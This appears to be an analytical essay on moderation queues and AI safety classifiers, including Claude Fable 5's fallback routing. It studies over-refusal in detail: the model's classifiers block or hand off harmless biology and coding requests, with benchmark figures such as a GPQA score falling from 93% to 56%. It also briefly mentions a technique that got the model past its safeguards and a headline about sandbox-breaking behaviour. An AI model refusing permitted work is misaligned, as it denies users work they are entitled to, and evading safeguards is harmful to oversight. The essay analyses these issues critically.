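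A reviewer who uses a stricter criterion for marking posts as harmful misses more harmful posts but wrongly marks fewer harmless ones. Suppose a reviewer misses 7% of harmful posts and wrongly marks 7% of harmless ones. The standard model assumes that the evidence for harmful and harmless posts follows two overlapping bell curves. Under that model, a criterion strict enough to raise misses to 30% would cut the share of harmless posts wrongly marked to 0.8%. The reviewer's decisions could then look more accurate overall, because most posts are harmless.

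If the effect applies to moderators, the catch rate s in the stopping rule depends on the routed share. When the smaller service adds its third band, the harm rate in the queue falls from 3.4% to just under 1%. If that lowered the catch rate from 90% to 80%, reviewers would make 15,000 more checks a day and stop 152 harmful messages instead of 153.

There seems to be no published test of this on content moderators. The professionals in the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled were radiologists and security officers, and their results did not differ reliably from those of novices. All the comparisons start from a prevalence of about 50%, far above that of most moderation queues. The criterion shift grew by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. If that rate held at low prevalence, a fall from 3.4% to 1% would shift the criterion by only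 about 0.13. But this extrapolates far beyond the data, and the shift would be larger if people respond to ratios instead of differences. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, so the average may be too high.

It is not even certain whether a queue with few violations makes moderators miss more of them or remove more harmless posts. A moderator usually sees the whole post and decides whether it breaks a rule, which is closer to sorting than to searching. In some sorting experiments without feedback, people who saw fewer examples of a category began to include milder cases in it. With feedback after each decision, people showed the usual effect and became more reluctant to use the category. Moderators who seldom learn whether their decisions were right might therefore remove more harmless posts when violations are rare.

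An operator can measure this by mixing known violations into the queue, varying the share of cases sent to review, and counting how many violations the reviewers catch. The hate speech study checked its annotators in a similar way, hiding four known examples in each batch of 2,500 tweets and requiring any annotator who missed one to redo the batch.

The low-prevalence effect is harder to prevent. In earlier experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback made people more willing to report rare targets afterwards, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets at a prevalence of 10% or 50%, and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. If they are right, shorter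 shifts may help too.

### Studies with a limited number of reviews

In 2021, Kivlichan and colleagues made an early attempt to measure what moderators add when they can review only a fixed share of comments. They found that reviewing the comments with the most uncertain model scores works better than reviewing the most toxic ones. They trained their classifiers on Wikipedia discussion comments and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on about a million comments from news sites. Simulated reviewers saw between 0.1% and 20% of the comments. On the Wikipedia comments, changing the order of the queue improved the combined performance of model and reviewers more than any change of model did.

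The main results don't include random review, but its efficiency would equal the model's error rate, because a random sample of comments should contain errors at the same rate as the full set. For the basic model, that rate was about 8% on Wikipedia and 4% on the news sites. Ranking by uncertainty beat ranking by toxicity by more than 30 percentage points at best, so its efficiency reached more than 30%, at least about four times that of random review.

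As with any router, that advantage has to shrink as reviewers see more comments. If the model is wrong about 4% of comments and reviewers read 20%, at most one review in five can correct a model error.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* used 540,000 labelled tweets in a similar simulation. About half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of classifier scores, roughly 16 times the share expected from random selection. But Twitter reported too few moderators to review most hateful tweets, and they would have reached from 1% of them in Spanish to 25% in German. If moderators had first reviewed the tweets with more early engagement, they would have prevented 24.5% of the engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages.

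The averages don't show how much the number of moderators needed varies by language. About 1,000 moderators could prevent most of the engagement with hateful tweets in German, while Arabic would need at least ten times as many. A moderator who reads only German can't help with an overfull Arabic queue, so a single threshold for all languages would over-route in some and under-route in others.

Twitter would have needed about 26,700 moderators to review 80% of hateful tweets in all eight languages. With three readers per tweet, they would get through 7.1 million tweets a day, of which about 180,000 (2.5%) would be hateful. The simulation assumes that they would recognise every hateful tweet. That is optimistic if the prevalence effect applies to them, since most of the low-prevalence experiments used similar rates, between 2% and 5%. Having three readers guards against one person's lapse,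 but it doesn't help if all three are reluctant to label tweets as hateful.

Both studies assume perfect reviewers, so they show how well a ranking fills a queue but not how well tired people work through it.

### What platforms found when they removed too much

In 2020, YouTube relied less on human moderators and took down more videos in one quarter than ever before, according to a report in The Verge that Makhijani and colleagues cite. It later put human moderators back to work. The record number of removals doesn't by itself show that YouTube was flagging too broadly because, as Wei and colleagues point out, removals can also rise because of more harmful material, stricter enforcement or changed rules.

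In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of posts a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistaken, excluding its action against large spam attacks. In January 2025 it announced that it would keep searching for illegal and very serious material but would rely more on user reports for the rest. It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. Meta reported that mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* puts the fall at more than 75% on a weekly basis.

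The digital rights group SMEX objected that a company that removes less will make fewer wrongful removals even if its judgement doesn't improve. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. If the share of removals that were mistaken stayed the same, a drop that large would more than halve the number of mistakes.

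Precision is a better measure because it doesn't depend on the number of removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts worldwide precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The December estimate implied precision of 80% to 90%, so it may have improved only a little. If so, much of the fall in mistakes came from removing less content, although the American and worldwide figures aren't directly comparable.

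Whether Meta had been over-enforcing depends on how much harm was prevented by the removals it stopped making. For most kinds of violation, prevalence (the share of views that go to violating posts) stayed about the same in early 2025, which suggests that those removals had prevented little harm. On Facebook, however, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in sharing in March. Graphic violence also rose there, from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, an increase of roughly 30% to 50% that Meta attributed partly to its work on reducing wrongful removals.

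Meta's later figures can't isolate the effect of the January decision, because both the labeling and the classifiers changed. Meta reported another rise in graphic violence in the third quarter, but attributed that quarter's increases largely to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affect how staff label the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) then describes a fall on Facebook from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% after an adjustment to its detection technology.

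### Why reversed appeals are not an error rate

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge moderation decisions. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and platforms have reversed 30% of them. This 30% can't be used as the error rate for all moderation decisions, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of the people affected.

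Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 50,000 of them wrongly. If users appeal 20% of the wrongful removals and 1% of the correct ones, the platform receives 10,000 justified appeals and 9,500 unjustified ones. If it decides them all correctly, it reverses 51% of the appealed decisions, although only 5% of its removals were wrong. The false positive rate, which is the share of harmless posts removed, is lower still, at 0.05% if the platform has 100 million harmless posts.

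Now suppose the appeal rate among users whose posts the platform rightly removed is 10% instead of 1%. The reversal rate drops to 9.5%, although the platform has made the same mistakes.

Reversal rates vary widely between platforms. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* tabulates the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. YouTube reversed its original decision in 9.6% of the complaints it decided, TikTok in 46.2% and the online shop SHEIN in 93.5%. YouTube also issued about 1.5 million suspensions for clearly unfounded complaints, so its low rate may partly reflect a large number of weak appeals. Online shops may have high rates because sellers can supply missing documents, in which case the first decision could have been reasonable on the evidence available.

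*Accounting for Trust and Safety* shows that successful appeals still give a lower bound on wrongful removals, however unrepresentative the people who appeal are. In the example, the true error rate is 5%, and 10,000 reversals among a million removals mean that at least 1% were wrong. That is enough to show that a platform broke a promise to keep its error rate below 0.5%, but not a promise to keep it below 2%, even though it broke that one too. The bound holds only if the reversals come from the same set of removals and the platform applied the same rules to the same evidence both times, which excludes posts it restored out of goodwill.

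Appeals are even less useful for judging whether a review queue is too long. When a moderator reads a harmless post and leaves it up, the user has nothing to appeal, so a platform could waste most of its reviewers' time without affecting its reversal rate. Wrongful automatic removals, however, add to the reviewers' work if people have to decide the appeals. The Commission's total averages more than 200,000 appeals a day over two years.

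### When a miss is grave

For some kinds of harm, a long queue of mostly harmless posts is worth reviewing. If a missed case does $100,000 of damage, checking posts at the smaller service's prices is worthwhile even when only one in 180,000 is harmful. Sexual abuse of a child, or a message from someone about to attempt suicide, could easily justify a figure that high.

Meta followed this reasoning in 2025 when it kept searching for the most serious violations but did less about milder ones. User reports are also a poor substitute for such searches in cases of child abuse, because people who exchange this material have no reason to report each other. Meta's apps sent over 1.7 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first quarter of 2025, and over 2.6 million in the fourth. More than 660,000 of the fourth-quarter reports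 concerned inappropriate interactions with children. These counts don't show how many reports were correct or helped a child, and the people who receive them also have queues to work through.

Delay also does more damage when the harm is grave. A message from a suicidal user that waits 13 hours may reach a reviewer too late, so broad flagging requires more reviewers or a strict order of urgency. Suppose the smaller service wants to check the 500 additional messages for signs of suicide risk and hires people to do 600 more checks a day for $300. If they work as a separate team, both queues have 100 spare checks a day and an average wait of 14 minutes. In a single shared queue, the wait would be only 7 minutes, because everyone could use the spare time. But a separate team keeps a sudden rise in false alarms from delaying every other serious post.

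The separate team might go days without seeing a real case, so the operator would have to mix in known examples to check whether its reviewers would still recognise one.

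## Judging systems that hand a user's request to another AI model

A fallback affects a harmless chatbot user immediately, whereas someone who writes a harmless post may never know that a moderator read and cleared it. A fallback prevents harm only where the weaker model's answer is less dangerous than the first model's would have been. In the stopping rule, s therefore stands for the share of harm that the weaker answer avoids, and the main downside is usually the loss to harmless users.

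### Claude Fable 5 from June to November 2026

The best-documented example is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic also released Mythos 5 that day, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, but only to a small group of vetted organisations. According to the launch announcement, Fable's classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers these requests instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic has since changed the safeguards several times and published a figure each time.

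| Date in 2026 | Change | Published figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches | Under 5% | Sessions with a fallback, in all fields |
| 30 June | New cybersecurity classifier | Over 99% | Blocked uses of one reported technique |
| 7 August | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer | Biology-related fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer | Cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's coding tool |
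| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer | All blocks, compared with Fable 5.1 |

The launch figure is low, even though the system sent almost all biology queries to a weaker model, because few sessions involve biology. Suppose 3 of every 100 sessions are about biology and all of them trigger a fallback, while only 1 of the other 97 does. The average rate is then 4%, but a biologist's rate is 100%. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, recorded fallbacks in about 8% of the tasks in its benchmark index, mostly on science questions. That is consistent with Anthropic's figure, because a benchmark can contain far more science than ordinary conversations.

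For biology, the launch classifier was close to a rule that flags every query on the topic. If it flagged 95% of biology queries, its lift among those queries could not exceed 1/0.95, or 1.05, so it would have done hardly better than flagging biology queries at random. If biology made up 3% of all queries, the same classifier could have a lift above 30 for dangerous biology requests over all traffic. Critics who call such a classifier near-random and defenders who call it selective may both be right, because they are measuring lift over different sets of queries.

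The June change is harder to justify by the harm it prevented. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The new classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only this known technique, so it can't be applied to other kinds of requests. Even for this technique, the classifier may have prevented almost no harm, because the requests it flags are answered by Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's own tests showed could find the same vulnerabilities.

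The classifier may also have been justified if it helped restore access to Fable 5. The US government put export controls on the model on 12 June, after learning of the Amazon report, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. The government had lifted the controls by the day Anthropic announced the new classifier. Restored access would be a benefit to users that a count of harmful requests would not include.

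### What a fall in fallbacks can mean

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should flag, describing harmless uses in more detail, and then retrained the classifier. The company checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content (dual-use content can be used for good or harm). The announcement doesn't include a miss rate, so the 85% is consistent with two very different outcomes.

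Suppose a service gets 100,000 biology requests, 100 of them dangerous. The old classifier flags 90,000, including all the dangerous ones, and the new one flags 13,500, which is 85% fewer. If the new classifier is much better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, it might still flag 98 of the dangerous ones. It would then free about 76,500 harmless requests and miss two dangerous ones, or one for every 38,000 freed. If the company only raised the threshold on a mediocre classifier, the new version might flag 60 of the dangerous requests and miss 40, or one for every 1,900 freed.

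Users would see the same improvement in both cases. If a fallback costs a harmless user $0.30, the better classifier is worthwhile as long as a missed request does less than about $11,500 of damage on average. The raised threshold is worthwhile only if the average damage is below about $570.

Anthropic's two descriptions of the same update apply the 85% reduction to different sets of requests. The August announcement says that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. The later *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, and that research queries still go to an Opus model. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 biology fallbacks at launch were elementary or medical and 4,000 were about research. An 85% fall in the first group alone would cut the total by only 51%. Both descriptions can be right only if research requests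 made up very few of the original fallbacks.

The September figure for cybersecurity also has two versions. Anthropic promises 60% fewer false positives in the summary of the Fable 5.1 announcement, but around 60% fewer interventions per session, which include correct blocks, in the detailed section. In both places, it attributes part of the fall to a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities.

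A policy change can reduce interventions even if the classifier doesn't become more accurate. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 1,000 times: 300 times on searches for vulnerabilities, 200 times on attempts to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a vulnerability) and 500 times on ordinary coding. Allowing the searches removes 300 interventions. If better training also cuts the mistakes on ordinary coding from 500 to 200, 400 interventions remain. The total has fallen by 60%, and half of that fall came from the policy change.

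Whether those 300 blocks were mistakes depends on the date. After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a list that sorted cybersecurity uses into four categories, from prohibited to benign. It wanted to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find, because attackers might gain a lot from them. By September, anyone could use Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities in source code, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. A block that followed the company's rules in July could be a false positive two months later.

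Changing which requests are handed off can be sensible. Anthropic had already argued that defenders gain more than attackers from reports of what to fix, which means the average harm from answering a request for such a report is small or even negative. But this justifies the change by a judgement about harm, which needs different evidence from a claim that the classifier has improved.

Anthropic measured the 60% cut against Fable 5's "previous safeguards", which presumably included the June classifier that flagged more routine coding, so the reduction from the launch level may be smaller. If that classifier had raised interventions from 100 to 150 per thousand sessions, a 60% cut would bring them to 60, only 40% below the launch level.

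The latest figures come from early testing of Fable 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, compared with Fable 5.1, blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity, 40% in biology and 55% overall. If nearly all blocks were in these two fields, cybersecurity accounted for about three-quarters of the blocks on Fable 5.1, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. Someone who met the safeguards on Fable 5.1 was therefore more likely to be a coder than a biologist, although a research biologist would still meet them far more often than a coder would.

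Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. If so, most of the fall came from better discrimination or from requests that posed little danger. An outsider could check Anthropic's claim by running both versions on the same harmful requests and comparing the share each missed.

### The safety margin and its critics

Anthropic's first argument for a wide margin is that intent is hard to judge, because dangerous and useful research can look the same. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and a vaccine researcher may need to grow the germ that the vaccine protects against. The company adds that capable attackers know this and make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Their requests would then score close to those of real researchers, so a classifier that let the researchers through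 would let the attackers through too.

Anthropic also says that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone. Biologists were no worse off with the broad classifier than with that delay, because they could use Opus either way, and programmers and lawyers got a better model sooner. But biologists were much worse off than they would have been with a narrower classifier. Comparing the broad classifier with a delay is fair if the company had no time to improve it, but this becomes less convincing with every month that passes, because a better classifier becomes the realistic alternative.

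A wide margin can also be permanent policy. Anthropic again chose a wider margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, and the model's safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Opus 5. This is consistent with the stopping rule, in which a larger H lowers the break-even harm rate. By the same reasoning, Anthropic could narrow the margin once other public models have the same capabilities, because blocking a request would then prevent less harm.

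Users began objecting within hours of the launch. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz set off the safeguards by using standard cancer terminology. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls the range of biology questions that triggered a fallback "sometimes comically" broad, but still considers Fable 5 the best model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* also describes the filters as sensitive and frustrating, but says Anthropic was entitled to use them and was being consistent.

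These complaints show that the classifiers flagged harmless requests, as Anthropic had said in advance they would. They can't show over-routing, because the people who complain don't know how many dangerous requests the same settings caught. The complaints also don't give an error rate, for the same reason that appeals don't.

Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, says in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Anthropic therefore loses business when it routes too much, while the damage from a missed request would fall mostly on other people. This gives it a commercial reason to keep narrowing its safety margin, so outsiders most need to see the miss rate when the number of fallbacks is falling.

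### Where the cost falls

The testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5 on its benchmarks shortly after the launch. Fable refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions that Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) used Opus 4.8 to answer the questions it refused. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, compares these results with scores that count every refusal as a failure. With refusals counted as failures, the overall index score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved Fable from second place to 94th.

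The two GPQA scores also give a range for how many questions Fable handed over. They differ by 37.6 percentage points, which is the share of all questions that Opus answered correctly after a handover. One model or the other got the remaining 6.8% wrong, so Fable handed over between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions. Since these are exam questions, nearly all of those fallbacks were probably unnecessary.

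How much performance a user loses to a block depends on what happens next. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus takes over automatically, so the user gets the 93.18% performance and loses at most 6.8 points compared with a perfect score. Developers who use Fable through its API get a refusal unless they turn on the fallback, and without it they lose at least 37.6 points. That is at least five times the loss in the apps, even though the classifier makes the same mistakes in both cases.

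Exam questions may make fallbacks look cheaper than they are, because Opus 4.8 is good at exams. In September, Vals AI tested Fable 5.1 with two Opus models as fallbacks, and Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to separate the tasks that involved a fallback from the rest:

| Benchmark | Tasks with a fallback | Solved with a fallback | Solved without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work in a computer's command line) | 23 of 267 | 16 of 23 (70%) | 211 of 244 (86%) |
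| SRE Bench (site reliability engineering, the work of keeping computer systems running) | 195 of 262 | 32 of 195 (16%) | 28 of 67 (42%) |

Three-quarters of the reliability tasks involved a fallback, even though Anthropic had just made these safeguards more precise. An average over all coding sessions would hide this high rate. But the gaps in success can't be attributed entirely to the weaker models, because the tasks that triggered a fallback may also have been harder.

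A fair comparison needs the same tasks with and without the safeguards. Anthropic can make one because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version of the command-line benchmark, Mythos solved 60.9% of tasks and Fable solved 55.8%, with Opus 4.8 completing the cybersecurity tasks for Fable. If none of those tasks is dangerous, the safeguards lower the score for harmless users by about 5 points. Few published figures measure the effect of false positives more directly, but this one covers a single benchmark, and some of the difference could be due to chance.

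Scores also leave out the work lost when a block interrupts a task. The bioinformatics company LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 still refused many harmless biology tasks, and on most of the company's benchmarks, the majority of refusals came after the model had started the analysis. In a typical case, it had already run four commands. LatchBio recommends setting up a fallback model to preserve this progress. A test by seconds0, which put 120 exam questions to Fable 5 and used Opus 4.8 as a control, found that a block appears as an error in Claude Code, and that a single error can stop the whole session if several AI agents are working together.

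### Vetting the users

Some false positives will remain however much the classifier improves. Anthropic gives the example of a penetration test, in which a security professional breaks into a client's system to find its weaknesses. An attacker would ask the model for the same help in the same words. The difference is who is asking and with whose permission, which a classifier can't determine from the request alone.

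Trusted access solves part of this problem by checking people or organisations in advance and giving them a less restricted version. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests a day for help with penetration tests, and 10 of them come from attackers. The harm rate is 0.1%, and no threshold can separate the two groups. If professionals who send 8,000 of the requests pass a check and move to the less restricted version, the other 2,000 requests still include all 10 harmful ones. With the same classifier, harmless fallbacks drop from 9,990 to 1,990, and the harm rate among blocked requests rises to 0.5%.

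A vetting mistake can do more damage than a classifier mistake, because an attacker who passes the check escapes the restrictions on every later request. Vetting also takes time and leaves people out. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. By then, the company had set up a Cyber Verification Program for defensive security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes both as recently expanded and open to applications from organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. A student or independent researcher may find it harder to qualify, and would then keep getting fallbacks for the same work.

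As more professionals move to the restricted programmes, the number of fallbacks among the remaining users should drop for that reason alone. Comparing fallback counts over time therefore also requires knowing how many requests have moved.

### OpenAI's rerouting of Codex requests

OpenAI has a similar system for Codex, its coding agent. When classifiers flag a request to GPT-5.3-Codex as possible cyber misuse, the system sends it to an earlier model, GPT-5.2. In February 2026, a fault made the system flag too many requests, so developers doing ordinary work got answers from GPT-5.2.

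A safety margin adds the requests closest to the threshold, which are the remaining requests most likely to be harmful, while a fault of this kind may add requests at any distance from the threshold. Suppose a coding service normally reroutes 1,000 of 100,000 requests and catches 40 of the 50 harmful ones. A fault then adds 9,000 others without regard to risk, which on average include one harmful request. The capture share rises from 80% to 82%, while the number of reroutes grows tenfold. The marginal lift is about 0.2, and no plausible value of H that led the company to stop at 1,000 reroutes would justify the other 9,000.

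Short faults also barely show up in monthly averages. If the routed share jumps from 1% to 10% for six hours, the average for a 30-day month rises only to 1.075%. A developer working during those hours may conclude that the model has got worse. Daily figures and a visible notice on every rerouted request would let both the developer and the company find the cause sooner.

### ChatGPT's router for sensitive conversations

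In September 2025, OpenAI began routing distressed ChatGPT users to a reasoning model, which is meant to give them a more careful answer. This safety router is separate from the general router introduced with GPT-5, which chose between a fast model and a slower one based on the difficulty of the question. OpenAI later withdrew the general router for some users. A complaint that the general router picked too weak a model for a maths problem is not evidence about the safety router.

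The usual complaint about the safety router is that it overrides the user's choice of model. Many users had selected GPT-4o, an older model whose warm style they liked, and objected when another model answered a message about their feelings. The replacement isn't necessarily less capable, so a benchmark would not show the loss, but its answer can still be worse for someone who wanted a familiar tone. A person who feels that the system has judged them unstable may also stop talking about the problem.

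OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. The share of users is higher because a person in distress also sends many ordinary messages, but needs only one such conversation to be counted. A routing rate has to be in the same unit as the estimate it is compared with.

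The estimates are harm rates, not routing rates, but they limit how precise the router can be. If it sent 1% of messages to the more careful model and only suicidal messages needed that model, at most one routed message in 20 would need it. That could be a good policy, because a slower answer is a minor inconvenience for most people and a bad answer to a suicidal person could lead to their death. If the router sent 10% of messages, the limit would be one in 200, and the case for routing would depend much more on how users feel about being switched.

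Even when a classifier correctly flags a conversation, switching models helps only if the new model gives a better answer. In OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, experts found 52% fewer undesired answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. If that result held in live traffic, switching models would reduce every 100 undesired answers from GPT-4o to about 48. The benefit would be smaller for users who had already chosen a newer model.

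OpenAI could measure this without leaving anyone in distress with the worse model. It could take a sample of routed messages, with suitable privacy protection, generate the answer the user's chosen model would have given, and ask clinicians to grade both answers without knowing which model wrote which. Messages just above the routing threshold would be the most informative, since these are the ones a small change in the threshold would affect.

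### Figures a provider would have to publish

An outsider who wants to tell over-routing from justified caution needs the following figures, separately for each field, such as biology or cybersecurity:

1. The share of requests that the system routes, for each product and at least weekly. Shares of sessions and users are useful additions but can't replace it. Five sessions with ten fallbacks each and five sessions with four fallbacks each count the same if the provider reports only how many sessions had a fallback.
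2. The share of harmful requests that the system misses, before and after every change, on the same test set and by severity. The number of test cases has to be there too. Anthropic's launch announcement reports that Fable 5 complied with none of an outside tester's single-message harmful cybersecurity requests, but not how many there were. By the rule of three, zero out of 30 would allow a miss rate of up to about 10%, and zero out of 3,000 a rate of up to about 0.1%.
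3. The harm rate in random samples of live requests from just above the threshold, just below it and far below it. A test set can't supply this.
4. The results of the old and the new classifier under both the old and the new definition of harm. These four results show how much of a fall in fallbacks comes from better discrimination and how much from a decision to allow more.
5. How often the fallback model gives the dangerous help anyway. If it does so in most cases, routing recovers little harm, however well the classifier picks out requests.
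6. The loss to harmless users, measured on the same tasks with and without the safeguards, along with the share of tasks that break off halfway.
7. The number of requests that have moved to trusted access, how many applicants the provider accepts and how long they wait.
8. The number of harmless fallbacks that the provider is willing to accept to stop one more harmful request of each severity. Without this, two people can agree on all the other figures and still disagree about whether the margin is too wide.

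Some of these figures could help attackers if published in detail, especially a breakdown of misses by type of request. An outside tester could hold the test set and publish only the totals. Anthropic already gives government testers access to its safeguards, and reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new version in June and judged them "extraordinarily strong". A miss rate for each version, with the number of requests it was based on, would have shown what benefit, if any, came with the additional false positives.
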